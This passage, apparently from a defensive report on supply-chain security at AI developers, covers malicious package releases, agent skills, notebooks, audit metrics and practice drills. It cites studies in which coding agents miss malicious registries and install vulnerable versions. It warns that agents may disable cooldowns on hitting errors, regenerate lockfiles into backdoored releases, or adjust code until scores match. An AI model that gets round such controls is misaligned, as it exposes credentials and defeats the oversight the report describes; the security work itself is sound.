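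Two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded the malware. It reached a limited group of internal source code repositories that the employees could open and stole some credentials from those repositories. OpenAI found that the attacker had taken no other information or code from the repositories. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, compromised its production systems, altered its software or used the stolen credentials.

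OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended the users' sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It temporarily restricted code deployment and hired an outside forensics firm.

The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for iOS, macOS and Windows, and its Android signing key was affected too. OpenAI replaced them as a precaution and re-signed all its apps. Mac users had until 12 June to update, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps with the old certificate. OpenAI announced this on 13 May, five days after the deadline for updating after the previous certificate change, which followed the Axios incident.

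A laptop can put a signing certificate at risk if it can open a repository that contains one, even if the certificate isn't stored on the laptop. A company can avoid this by keeping its signing keys in a service that signs files on request but never gives out the keys. Malware on an employee's laptop might still request a signature, but the service would log the request, and the company wouldn't have to replace certificates on four platforms.

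After the Axios incident, OpenAI began to strengthen protection of credentials in its build pipeline, introduce installer settings such as minimumReleaseAge, and deploy software that checks the provenance of new packages. The rollout was phased, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download, which is credible because the malicious release was new. A provenance check alone would probably have let the release through, since it came from TanStack's real release pipeline.

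### What 95% coverage leaves open

Suppose a company has 5,000 machines and has put a cooldown on 95% of them. The other 250 are still open. Suppose also that one unprotected machine in 200 would install a particular malicious release before the registry removes it. (The rate is invented, and the calculation treats the machines as independent.)

| Machines with the cooldown | Machines still open | Expected infections | Chance of at least one |
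|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 500 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 95% | 250 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 99% | 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 5 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

At 95% coverage, the company prevents almost 24 of the 25 infections, which makes the cleanup much smaller, but it will still probably have an incident. With five such attacks in a year, an incident would be almost certain at 95% coverage and 71% likely even at 99%.

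The average also doesn't show which machines are left. The last ones in a rollout are often those with unusual setups, and their owners may be the engineers who install the most software. An infection will do far less damage if none of the 250 open machines belongs to someone who can reach signing keys, model weights or the build system, so a company can start the rollout with those people.

Counting machines can also overstate coverage, because each installer has its own settings. If a company configures npm, pnpm, Yarn, pip and uv, each on 98% of its machines, and the gaps are independent, only about 90% of the machines have all five configured. In a fleet of 5,000, around 480 machines would lack the settings for at least one installer.

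### Agents as installers

The evidence is mixed on whether coding agents add more packages than people do. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency, and 75% of those specified a version.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted every dependency that agents and people added, removed or updated. Its figures work out at about 1.6 dependencies per change for agents and 9.6 for people. The people may have been doing different work, so this doesn't show that agents are more restrained.

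Agents can still install more packages in total because they write so much code. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they added dependencies at the same rate per line of code, there would be eight times as many to check. Counts of proposed changes also leave out the packages an agent installs, tries and discards, any of which could contain malware.

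Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities more often than people did, in 2.46% of cases compared with 1.64%. A patched version was available for 87% of the vulnerable versions the agents chose. Fixing the agents' choices required moving to a new major version 37% of the time, compared with 13% for people, which suggests that the agents may have picked old versions from their training data. The agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

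An agent can also undo an existing control. Nesbitt warns in *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) that an agent told to fix a build may regenerate the lockfile and pull in a backdoored release that the old lockfile would have kept out. Because the build then works, nobody has much reason to look at the new lockfile.

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested whether agents notice traps in a project's setup instructions. They asked agents to set up a freshly copied project, without any warning about security. They tested nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses, the programs that run a model's commands and control its permissions. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the trap before installing anything. The table gives totals across all nine combinations.

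| Trap | Runs in which the agent passed |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as "tranformers" | 268 of 270 |
| Missing or changed separator, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | 217 of 270 |
| Install command that uses an unknown registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
| Unknown registry listed inside the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| Error message that tells the user to install a package | 90 of 90 |

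The agents were good at spotting bad package names but poor at questioning where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that security advisories in the training data often mention misspelled names, whereas extra registries are routine in company projects. People may well miss an unknown registry too, but the study didn't test them.

The harness affected the results as much as the model did. Claude Opus 4.8 detected a malicious registry on the local machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, with identical project files. When the registry was on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every run in Claude Code but passed every run in Copilot CLI. A company therefore has to test the combination of model and harness its engineers use, and test it again after either changes. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer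 ones may do better.

Security instructions helped only with the problem they described. A prompt about package sources raised detection of the registry in the requirements file from zero to 93% on three OpenAI models, but did not improve detection of vulnerable versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions, its detection of vulnerable ones rose from 2 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

### Names that models make up

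Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can register the invented names, a trick known as slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against PyPI and npm. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The much higher figures that still circulate come from a test of models from 2024, in which open models averaged 21.7% and commercial ones 5.2%. The open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between the two groups has closed, at least among leading models.

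All five models invented the same 104 package names. This overlap helps an attacker, because registering one name could reach users of several companies' models. Outsiders can't register four of the names, and the registries' own rules may block others.

Few people seem to be exploiting the invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless reservations. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the test could have detected only a large increase. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

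Suppose a company's agents name 1,000 packages a day, 4% of them invented, and strangers have now registered 1% of the invented names. The agents would then name a stranger's package about once every two or three days. That is probably too high for current agents, because the models in the test answered from memory and an agent can look a name up. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used the package Celery, without naming it in the instructions, and every model worked out the correct name in every run. Celery is well known, though, so this was an easy case.

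*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own machine and found that half of the package names the models invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. An agent that only checks whether a package exists would accept all of those, so it also needs to check the package's age, its download count and whether its description matches the job.

### Add-ons that change after review

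Agents can also use add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and often scripts. The agent loads it when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, note that the major public marketplaces for skills don't require a security review.

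A skill can pass a careful review and become dangerous later without anyone editing it. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* gives an example in which a skill formats code with a Python script. The top of the script lists two well-known packages, requests and beautifulsoup4, without version numbers, so uv installs the current versions when the agent runs it. If an attacker hijacks one of the packages a month after the review, the next run installs the malware.

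Pinning the script's dependencies with hashes, as in any other project, would fix this, but skill authors often don't think of a 40-line script as a project. A cooldown in uv's settings would help protect against short-lived malicious releases.

A skill can also change after a user approves it, and that single approval covers later versions as well as later sessions. The agent usually sees only a script's output, not its code, so it is unlikely to notice a change in the script. Nesbitt explains in *skills registry threat models* (2026) that most agents load the description of every installed skill into their instructions on every turn, so a skill's author can influence the agent even if the user never runs the skill.

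Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign in which malicious agent skills were installed more than 1.7 million times and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' machines and build servers. The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of a warning, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines. Deleting a skill may not be enough, because the skill can write instructions into files that the agent reads at the start of every session.

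A company can avoid most of this by copying approved skills into its own repository and reviewing each update. Nesbitt's *package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) recommends that companies treat skills and plugins as dependencies, whatever their makers call them.

### Keeping bad packages off the machine

The easiest remedy is for the company to manage installer settings centrally. Its device-management software can put a cooldown and the mirror's address on every laptop without users having to do anything. These settings would have stopped the download in OpenAI's case. But a command-line option or a project's own settings can often override the central ones, and an agent that hits a cooldown error may find the option that turns the cooldown off. Agents also often work in containers, which don't automatically inherit the laptop's settings, so the company has to build the same settings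 into its container images.

A filter between the company's machines and registries such as PyPI and npm can hide new releases and block known malware, as a mirror can. Unlike a mirror, it doesn't depend on each installer's settings, because all traffic to the registries passes through it. It can also refuse any package first released less than 30 days ago. This would stop an agent from installing a package that an attacker had recently published under a name the agent made up, but not one published before the 30-day cutoff.

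The filter works only if traffic reaches it. A laptop on hotel wifi may connect directly to PyPI unless the company forces its traffic through a company connection. Connections to registries are encrypted, so the filter can inspect them only if every machine has a company certificate, which brings back the rollout problem. If exceptions for brand-new releases take a day, the researcher will be tempted to use her phone's connection.

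A check on the machine itself can provide some of the same protection. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a 400-line program that examines each `pip install` command before Claude Code runs it. It looks up the package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities, and blocks anything suspicious. The program caught 10 of the 11 traps they tried it on and wrongly flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most popular packages. They had designed it for those traps, so it would probably do worse against new ones. It also misses installations that don't name a package on the command line, such as when uv automatically installs packages for a skill's script.

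### Limiting what a bad package can take

Remote development machines can limit the damage after malware has got in. At Anthropic, engineers write code on virtual machines in a data centre, and agents on those machines can connect only to a list of approved destinations. Clinton calls the move relatively painless. He presents it mainly as a defence against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. It should work about as well against a malicious package that an agent installs, because the malware could read the machine's credentials but would have trouble sending them to the attacker.

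The list has to include some useful services, and an attacker can use those too. If it includes a public code host such as GitHub, malware could create a repository there and upload the stolen tokens. Clinton says Anthropic keeps the list small and monitors the services on it, which makes this riskier for the attacker. His description covers traffic from agents, so it's unclear whether the same list applies to commands that engineers type themselves. The researcher also still has her laptop, and if she can't install shardloader on the remote machine, she may well try it there.

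Short-lived credentials reduce the value of what malware steals. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who buys it a week later, whereas an ordinary access token may work for months. But an automated attack can finish before the token expires. In the TanStack attack, the attacker used a short-lived publishing token to publish all 84 malicious versions within six minutes. Malware that stays on a laptop can also request new tokens for as long as the user is logged in. Limiting what each token can do therefore helps more, as does requiring a tap on a physical security key for the most sensitive actions, such as publishing a package or opening a repository that holds secrets.

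Agents should have their own accounts with only the permissions their task requires. An agent started from a researcher's command line normally inherits her SSH keys and cloud logins, and so does any package it installs. Anthropic gives each agent a single-purpose identity. Its incident-response agent, for example, can only read production logs, write documents and post in company channels. Clinton says Anthropic also logs every agent action and treats agents as a new type of insider threat.

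Separate accounts protect the researcher's credentials only while the agent's work stays in the agent's account. Suppose an agent adds a malicious package to a branch of her project and installs it under its own account, which holds little worth stealing. When she then downloads the branch to her laptop to try it, her installer fetches the same package and runs it with all her permissions. She should test the branch on an isolated remote machine first, or at least read the lockfile changes before installing anything.

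## Notebooks and short-lived research environments

The researcher will probably try shardloader in a notebook first. Notebooks suit research because she can change one line, rerun only that part and see the result at once. But a notebook keeps a poor record of what she ran and which packages she installed, so the company may not know which packages it needs to check.

### Hidden state and untracked installs

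A notebook is a file divided into cells, each holding text or a few lines of code. When a researcher runs a cell, a Python process called the kernel executes the code, and the notebook saves the output below the cell. The kernel keeps variables and loaded packages in memory until someone restarts it.

A researcher can run a notebook's cells in any order, run one repeatedly, or delete one after using it. The kernel keeps whatever the deleted cell created. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) describes a course notebook that calls a function named softmax that the file doesn't define. The saved output looks correct because the author's kernel still had the definition in memory. Anyone who runs the notebook with a fresh kernel gets an error.

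Installing a package from a notebook cell can leave the kernel running a mixture of two versions of another package. Suppose a researcher runs `%pip install shardloader`. Her environment, the folder of packages that the kernel uses, contains arraykit 1.9, but shardloader needs 2.1. pip replaces the files on disk, but the kernel keeps using the parts of 1.9 it has already loaded. If her code then loads another part of arraykit, that part comes from 2.1. Until she restarts the kernel, she is running a combination that arraykit's maintainers never tested.

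pip prints the versions it installs, and the notebook saves that text unless someone clears it. The text isn't a lockfile, because it has no hashes and leaves out packages that were installed earlier by other means. If several notebooks share the environment, her install changes all of them, and their files contain no sign of it.

A Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML. When a cell fails because a module is missing, people are tempted to install a package with the module's name, and that package might belong to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues' program for repairing notebooks did the same thing automatically. It tried the module's name first and asked a language model for a better one only if the installation failed. That was reasonable in a test environment, but it would be risky on a machine that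 holds credentials.

### Habits that bypass the controls

Researchers often install nightly builds, because a stable release with support for a new accelerator may be months away. A cooldown hides the newest builds, and a lockfile is out of date the next day. The people who installed the fake torchtriton package in 2022 got it by installing PyTorch nightly builds. A team can reduce the risk by choosing one dated build, copying it to the mirror, and moving to a later build only when it needs something new.

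Researchers also install packages from a code repository's latest commit, with a command such as `pip install git+https://…`. This code bypasses the registry's scanners, and uv's cutoff date doesn't apply to it. Installing it also runs the project's build code on the researcher's machine. A full commit hash in the address pins the source but not the dependencies.

People also copy a colleague's working environment, because copying the folder takes minutes and recreating it could take a day. The copy includes every package the colleague ever tried, along with any malware. The second machine didn't download these packages through the mirror, so the mirror's log won't show that it has them. Sharing a lockfile would be much safer, but the colleague may not have one.

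### How often public notebooks still run

Several studies have tried to rerun other people's published notebooks. One of the older ones, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019), examined 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub. About 24% ran and 4% gave the original results, according to a summary in *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*.

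In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) recorded where notebooks failed in tests run in 2023. Of 22,578 Python notebooks, 15,817 declared their dependencies in a standard file. All the declared packages could still be installed for 10,388 of those. Only 1,203 ran without errors, and 879 gave identical results.

Two newer studies are large enough to compare. Nguyen and colleagues tested popular notebooks, drawn from GitHub projects with at least four stars. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues took 443 notebooks from the earlier biomedical collection, inferred missing dependencies from the import statements, and ran each project in its own container.

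| Study | Notebooks run | Ran without errors | Gave identical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 | 1,203 (11.6%) | 879 (8.5%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 | 7,887 (18.5%) | Not tested |
| Samuel and colleagues | 443 | 59 (13.3%) | 15 (3.4%) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Samuel and Mietchen's row includes only notebooks whose packages installed successfully. But missing packages were a major cause of failure in both newer studies. Nguyen and colleagues found that 55% of all their notebooks stopped because of a missing module, and that only about a quarter came with a requirements file. Undefined names, the usual symptom of hidden state, stopped fewer than 1%. Among popular notebooks, running cells out of order seems to be a much smaller problem than failing to list the packages.

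In Samuel and colleagues' test, containers fixed the installation errors in 64 of 96 projects that had previously failed to install, but many notebooks then failed for another reason, such as a missing data file. The rebuilt environment was also partly guesswork because import statements don't include version numbers. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) had similar results on a small scale, fully reproducing only two of 19 notebooks. Eleven failed because of missing data and four because of imports or incompatible packages.

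Notebooks inside an AI developer probably run successfully more often than those in the studies, since colleagues share data and machines. The studies also didn't test security. But if nobody can list a notebook's packages, a reviewer can't approve them, and the security team can't tell from the file whether the notebook used a malicious release. LiteLLM's users had to check twice in 2026 whether they had used one.

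### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, gets 15 to 20 million installs a week by PyPI's estimate, often because another package depends on it.

Attackers got into LiteLLM's build pipeline through Trivy, a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. They had already compromised Trivy, and the pipeline installed it automatically without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, says it was also a mistake to run all the pipeline's steps in one environment and to keep long-lived credentials for publishing releases there, where the compromised scanner could read them.

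The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI on 24 March. They didn't have to change LiteLLM's main source code, and neither version had a matching release on GitHub. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, version 1.82.7 ran its malware only if a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server, while version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, ran it whenever Python started. A bug made the later version launch more and more copies of itself, which is how people noticed it.

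The published accounts disagree about how long the versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes and FutureSearch says 46, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI is probably right, because it carried out the quarantine and received the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, when the versions would already have been gone according to the shorter estimates. The download counts are also consistent with the longer period. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period.

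A download isn't the same as an infected machine. One automated job can download a package many times, and one mirror can pass a single download to hundreds of machines. Estimates of the wider exposure are even less certain:

- FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, and estimated that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Someone could therefore have installed the malware without knowing that LiteLLM was involved.
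- The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK describes these numbers as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification.

CloudSEK's pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count. Unless most of the pipelines got their copies from caches, CloudSEK's figure must include many that could have installed the malware but didn't.

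LiteLLM replaced its credentials and paused releases. On 30 March it published a clean version from a new pipeline with separate environments, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It also adopted PyPI's trusted publishing, which gives the pipeline a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal.

### LiteLLM in October

Seven months later, an attacker took control of LiteLLM's release process. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give this timeline:

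| Date, with times in UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal platform for coding agents. Staff soon remove the file but never revoke the key |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and finds a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner |
| After 10 October | The attacker uses that access to steal two engineers' tokens |
| Week of the attack | LiteLLM temporarily lets any two engineers start and approve a release |
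| 21 October, 11:40 | The official pipeline publishes the malicious version 1.107.0 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM discovers the release |
| 13:23 | The release is no longer available on PyPI |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the infected container images |

The agent platform needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it the owner's token instead of one from a separate account with few permissions, so one forgotten key gave access to every repository.

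LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve releases, but it had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and a second engineer's token to approve it. Keeping the rule might not have stopped the attack, since Jensen and Wang point out that an owner could have switched it off.

After the March attack, FutureSearch argued that trusted publishing would have prevented it. It probably would have, since the attackers published from outside the pipeline. It was no help in October, when the real pipeline built and signed the malware. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, the company has signed releases without a stored key since November. That gives an attacker one less secret to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release.

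A one-day cooldown or an unchanged lockfile would have kept out the malicious releases in both March and October.

Wiz estimated that the October release was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). That is roughly 475 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March by PyPI's figures. The lower rate may mean that more people were using lockfiles or cooldowns by October, but Wiz may also have counted downloads differently from PyPI.

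Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon cloud logins. Criminals use such logins to run models at the victim's expense. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

### Why startup code endangers every kernel

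Malware in a package's ordinary code runs only when a program imports that code. Startup code can run as soon as Python starts, without an import, so starting a notebook kernel, which is a Python process, can trigger it. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), found that the October malware also used Python's startup mechanism.

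Suppose 12 researchers share an environment and one of them installs a malicious release of LiteLLM. Kernels that are already running may be unaffected at first, but researchers often restart kernels to clear memory or fix an error. Each of the other 11 would run the malware at their next restart, with their own permissions, even if their notebooks didn't use LiteLLM. A scheduled job that used the same environment would run it too.

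Deleting the notebook or its install cell wouldn't remove the malware. The company should discard the environment, check the machine for anything the malware left elsewhere, and replace the credentials of everyone who started Python there after the install. This is a strong reason to give each person, or preferably each project, a separate environment.

### Kernels that a company can rebuild

A company can supply prebuilt kernels, each made from a lockfile of approved packages. A researcher who opens a kernel dated 30 November gets the same versions of Python, PyTorch and arraykit as everyone else who uses it. The package folder is read-only, so anything she installs goes into a temporary layer that only her session can use. The platform records the contents of that layer.

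Kernels with the large packages already installed make most sessions faster to start. The company doesn't have to write all the software itself, because the free tool repo2docker builds a container from a project's configuration files. The main risk is that one bad package in a popular kernel would reach everyone who uses that kernel. New versions should therefore pass review and a cooldown before they go into a kernel, and the company should rebuild the kernels regularly to include security fixes.

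Extra package installs can be limited by upload date. The company can set a cooldown, which blocks recently uploaded versions, in the kernel's settings so that it applies to every ordinary install from a cell. The researcher can also save a fixed cutoff date with any notebook she wants to rerun later. Nightly builds may need an exception if their index doesn't provide upload times.

Some environments should also be disposable, with a set lifetime and no valuable credentials. *What RSEs should know about supply chain security* (Woodbridge, 2026), a talk for research software engineers, recommends isolated environments and expiring tokens with narrow permissions. A one-hour token stolen at noon on 21 October would have expired before the attacker was seen testing logins, around 16:10. But malware that stays in the environment can steal the next token too, so the environment also has to expire.

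Coding agents may help move old notebooks into new kernels. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) presents an agent that runs a notebook from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and repeatedly repairs it, trying both to remove errors and to bring the model's score close to the one originally reported. Checking the score is useful because a notebook can run without errors and still give different results. However, an agent that adjusts the code until the score matches could hide a real difference between package versions. If the agent replaces any packages, the new ones also need approval.

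### Three tiers of research code

A company can choose the controls for each notebook based on what its code can reach and who depends on it, since giving every notebook the controls that a large training run needs would be wasteful. The scheme below is one workable version. Its delays are estimates that assume software handles most of the review.

| | Exploration | Shared experiments | Large training runs |
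|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | One person tries an idea | A team reuses the code or schedules it | The company trains or changes an important model |
| Access | Public or sample data | Internal data and small models | Current weights and private training data |
| Packages | Anything from the mirror that is at least three days old and not known to be malicious | Locked versions that have passed review | Approved packages, with compiled ones built in isolation where possible |
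| Environment | A prebuilt kernel with temporary installs, deleted after a week | A kernel built from the lockfile, with no installs from cells | A fixed image that the cluster checks before the job starts |
| Added delay | Seconds, or up to three days for a new release | Under an hour if software approves everything, about a day if a person has to look | One to two weeks for new packages, minutes for approved ones |

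The platform should decide when code needs stricter controls, because a researcher in a hurry will tend to think her own code is harmless. Exploration code becomes a shared experiment when a second person wants to run it, when someone schedules it, or when its owner wants to keep it for more than a week. It needs the controls for large training runs when it requests current weights, private training data, or more than a set number of accelerators. The cluster can refuse any job that doesn't meet the required controls.

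The researcher's data loader could go through the tiers like this:

1. On Monday she opens an exploration kernel and installs shardloader. The mirror hides version 1.4.3, released on Sunday, so she gets 1.4.2. Her first test suggests that it loads data 30% faster. She restarts the kernel and runs every cell from the top, and the gain falls to 12%. The first test had used a smaller dataset, loaded by a cell she had since deleted. Apart from the restart, she has lost only a few seconds.
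2. On Tuesday two colleagues want to try it. The platform creates a lockfile, builds a clean kernel and runs the notebook again. It fails because she had installed a plotting library by hand and never listed it. She adds the library. Software approves everything except arraykit and one other package, and a person clears those two on Wednesday.
3. Two weeks later the team finds that shardloader would cut the cost of a $1 million training run by 3%. The researcher moves the useful code from the notebook into an ordinary Python file, with tests, so that reviewers don't have to guess the order of the cells. The company finds owners for the new packages, compiles arraykit in isolation and compares a short training run with the old and new loaders. This takes nine working days.

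If a run has to start with the old loader during those nine days, the company loses that saving, but the saving is small compared with the value of the weights an unchecked package could access.

The savings come mostly from packages that never leave exploration. Suppose the researcher tries 40 packages in a year, shares eight of them and uses one in a large run. If she waits one day for each shared package and nine for the large run, she waits 17 working days. Putting all 40 through the full nine-day process would add up to 360 working days of waiting. Many of those waits would overlap, but she would probably start bypassing the process well before the year ended.

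The platform also has to control what moves to less protected tiers. A notebook file contains its saved outputs, which can include samples of private data or a password someone printed while debugging. If a colleague copies a notebook from a shared experiment into an exploration environment, those outputs go with it. The platform can prevent most of these leaks by clearing outputs whenever a notebook moves to a less protected tier.

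Interpretability research fits the scheme badly because it needs both current weights and quick experiments. One compromise is a notebook inside the protected area that has no internet access and can load only packages approved in review. Researchers could still change their own code freely. This setup is looser than the draft SL5 standard, so a company that allows it accepts more risk in exchange for faster research.

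## Judging whether a developer's controls work

A few carefully defined measurements and a practice attack are better evidence of whether a developer's controls work than written policies and high coverage percentages. Auditors, regulators and new heads of security usually receive the policies and percentages, which don't show whether a malicious release would reach the training cluster or how long it would stay there.

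### Five measurements

The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with verified provenance | Running jobs whose image and packages all passed the check ÷ all running jobs | 1,840 ÷ 2,000 = 92% |
| Machines with managed installer settings | Machines on which every installer has the company's settings ÷ all machines that install packages | 4,650 ÷ 5,000 = 93% |
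| Time to approve a package | Median time from request to decision | 2 minutes |
| Time from security fix to deployment | Day the last vulnerable copy stopped running − day the fix came out | 29 June − 1 June = 28 days |
| Overrides | Emergency overrides ÷ job starts | 42 ÷ 14,000 = 3 per 1,000 |

Each of these numbers can look good even when there is a problem. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 running jobs can read current model weights, and 12 of those 40 are among the 160 unverified jobs. Coverage is then 92% overall but only 70% for the jobs that matter most, so the company should report coverage for those jobs separately.

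An auditor should measure how many machines have the required installer settings as a share of all the laptops, servers and containers that downloaded a package in the past month, according to the network logs. The usual mistake is to rely on the report from device-management software, which counts only the machines it manages and can easily show 100% even if other machines lack the settings.

The median approval time per package can be misleading because people rarely need just one package. Suppose software approves 95% of packages in two minutes and the other 5% wait three days for a person to review them. The median is two minutes. But if a researcher needs 25 packages, the chance that at least one has to wait is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72% (if the packages are independent), so most requests of that size would take three days. The company should time whole requests, including any that people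 gave up on.

For security fixes, there is a published yardstick. RAND, a US research organization, defined five security levels for AI developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. They run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND gives these example deadlines for installing security updates:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Personal devices | Production systems |
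|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 7 days | 21 days |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 days for critical updates | 7 days for critical updates |

The 28 days in the example would miss every one of these deadlines. A seven-day cooldown with no exception for security fixes would use up the whole SL3 allowance for production systems. A three-week training run that loads its packages only at the start will also miss the seven-day deadline for any critical fix released in its first two weeks, unless someone restarts it. The auditor should include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, at their current age, because leaving them out understates how long the company takes to fix flaws.

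An override rate of zero on a busy cluster is as suspicious as a high one, because researchers may be bypassing the check without leaving a record. Comparing the override log with downloads from the cluster would help show whether they are.

As a sixth measure, a company with a deadline for resolving breaches of its third-party policy could report how many have passed it. Google, for example, expects someone to fix a package that breaks its policy or obtain an exception within two months, and in severe cases it may hide or delete the package first.

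Most of these numbers come from the systems the auditor is supposed to be testing, so she should also check some jobs by hand. She could pick 30 running jobs at random and trace every package in them to an approval and a matching hash. If all 30 pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. She would need about 300 clean jobs to conclude that the rate is below 1%. She would do better to check all 40 jobs that can read the weights and then sample the rest.

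### A drill with a harmless package

A drill tests whether the company can find and remove a bad package. Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* lists three places where a company must delete a malicious component: the developer's desktop, the package cache, and any production software that used it. An AI developer should add container images, notebook environments, and the containers where coding agents work to this list.

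The drill could go like this:

1. A small team writes a package that does nothing and gives it a name nobody would type by accident. It publishes the package on a private test registry that the company's mirror treats like PyPI, so that no outsider can download it.
2. The team tries to install the package in 20 places and records which control, if any, stops each attempt. Where a control works, the team plants a copy anyway, because it also wants to test the search.
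3. It publishes a second version and waits a day. Any project that picks up the new version by itself has no working lockfile or cooldown.
4. It gives the staff on call the package's name and the bad version numbers, which is about as much as a public warning would contain, and starts the clock.
5. The staff block the package, find the copies and remove them. The team records the time of the block, of each discovery and of the last removal.
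6. A week later, the team looks again, because an old container image or a restored cache can bring the package back.

The package shouldn't report its own location, since the staff couldn't count on that from real malware. They have to find it with the company's records, and only the drill team has the full list of copies. The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| Place | Copies planted | Copies found within a day |
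|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 6 | 5 |
| Coding agents' containers | 4 | 1 |
| Notebook environments | 4 | 2 |
| Build pipelines | 3 | 3 |
| Training cluster | 3 | 3 |

This company found 14 of 20 copies (70%). It would do well to spend its next month on records of what agents and notebooks install, not on the cluster.

Removing the package is only part of the response, because real malware may have stolen credentials in its first seconds. For each copy, the staff should list every credential the package could have read and how long each would take to replace. OpenAI needed several weeks to replace one signing certificate after the Axios incident.

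The drill doesn't test whether the company's scanners would recognise malware, because the package is harmless. To test that, the security team has to plant realistic samples in the review queue.

A related test checks whether code on an isolated network can get data out. At SL4, RAND recommends placing software beside the weights that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. Many classified government networks run automated tests of this type. One expert told RAND that such networks, which are supposed to have no internet connection, had about 300 unintended communications a year. An AI developer that has never found a leak in its own isolated network has probably not tested it thoroughly.

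### RAND's levels and outside code

RAND's requirements for third-party software get much stricter from level to level, and each level includes everything below it:

| Level | Main requirements for third-party software |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the security reputation of important software and compare it with the alternatives |
| SL2 | Have the security team review every new supplier, and follow the secure development framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
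| SL3 | Keep an inventory of all installed software, and use as little outside code as possible in programs that access the weights |
| SL4 | Run only software on an approved list, normally after a thorough security review, and require SLSA Level 3 for all of it |
| SL5 | Use only software built internally, or developed or recommended by an extremely reliable source |

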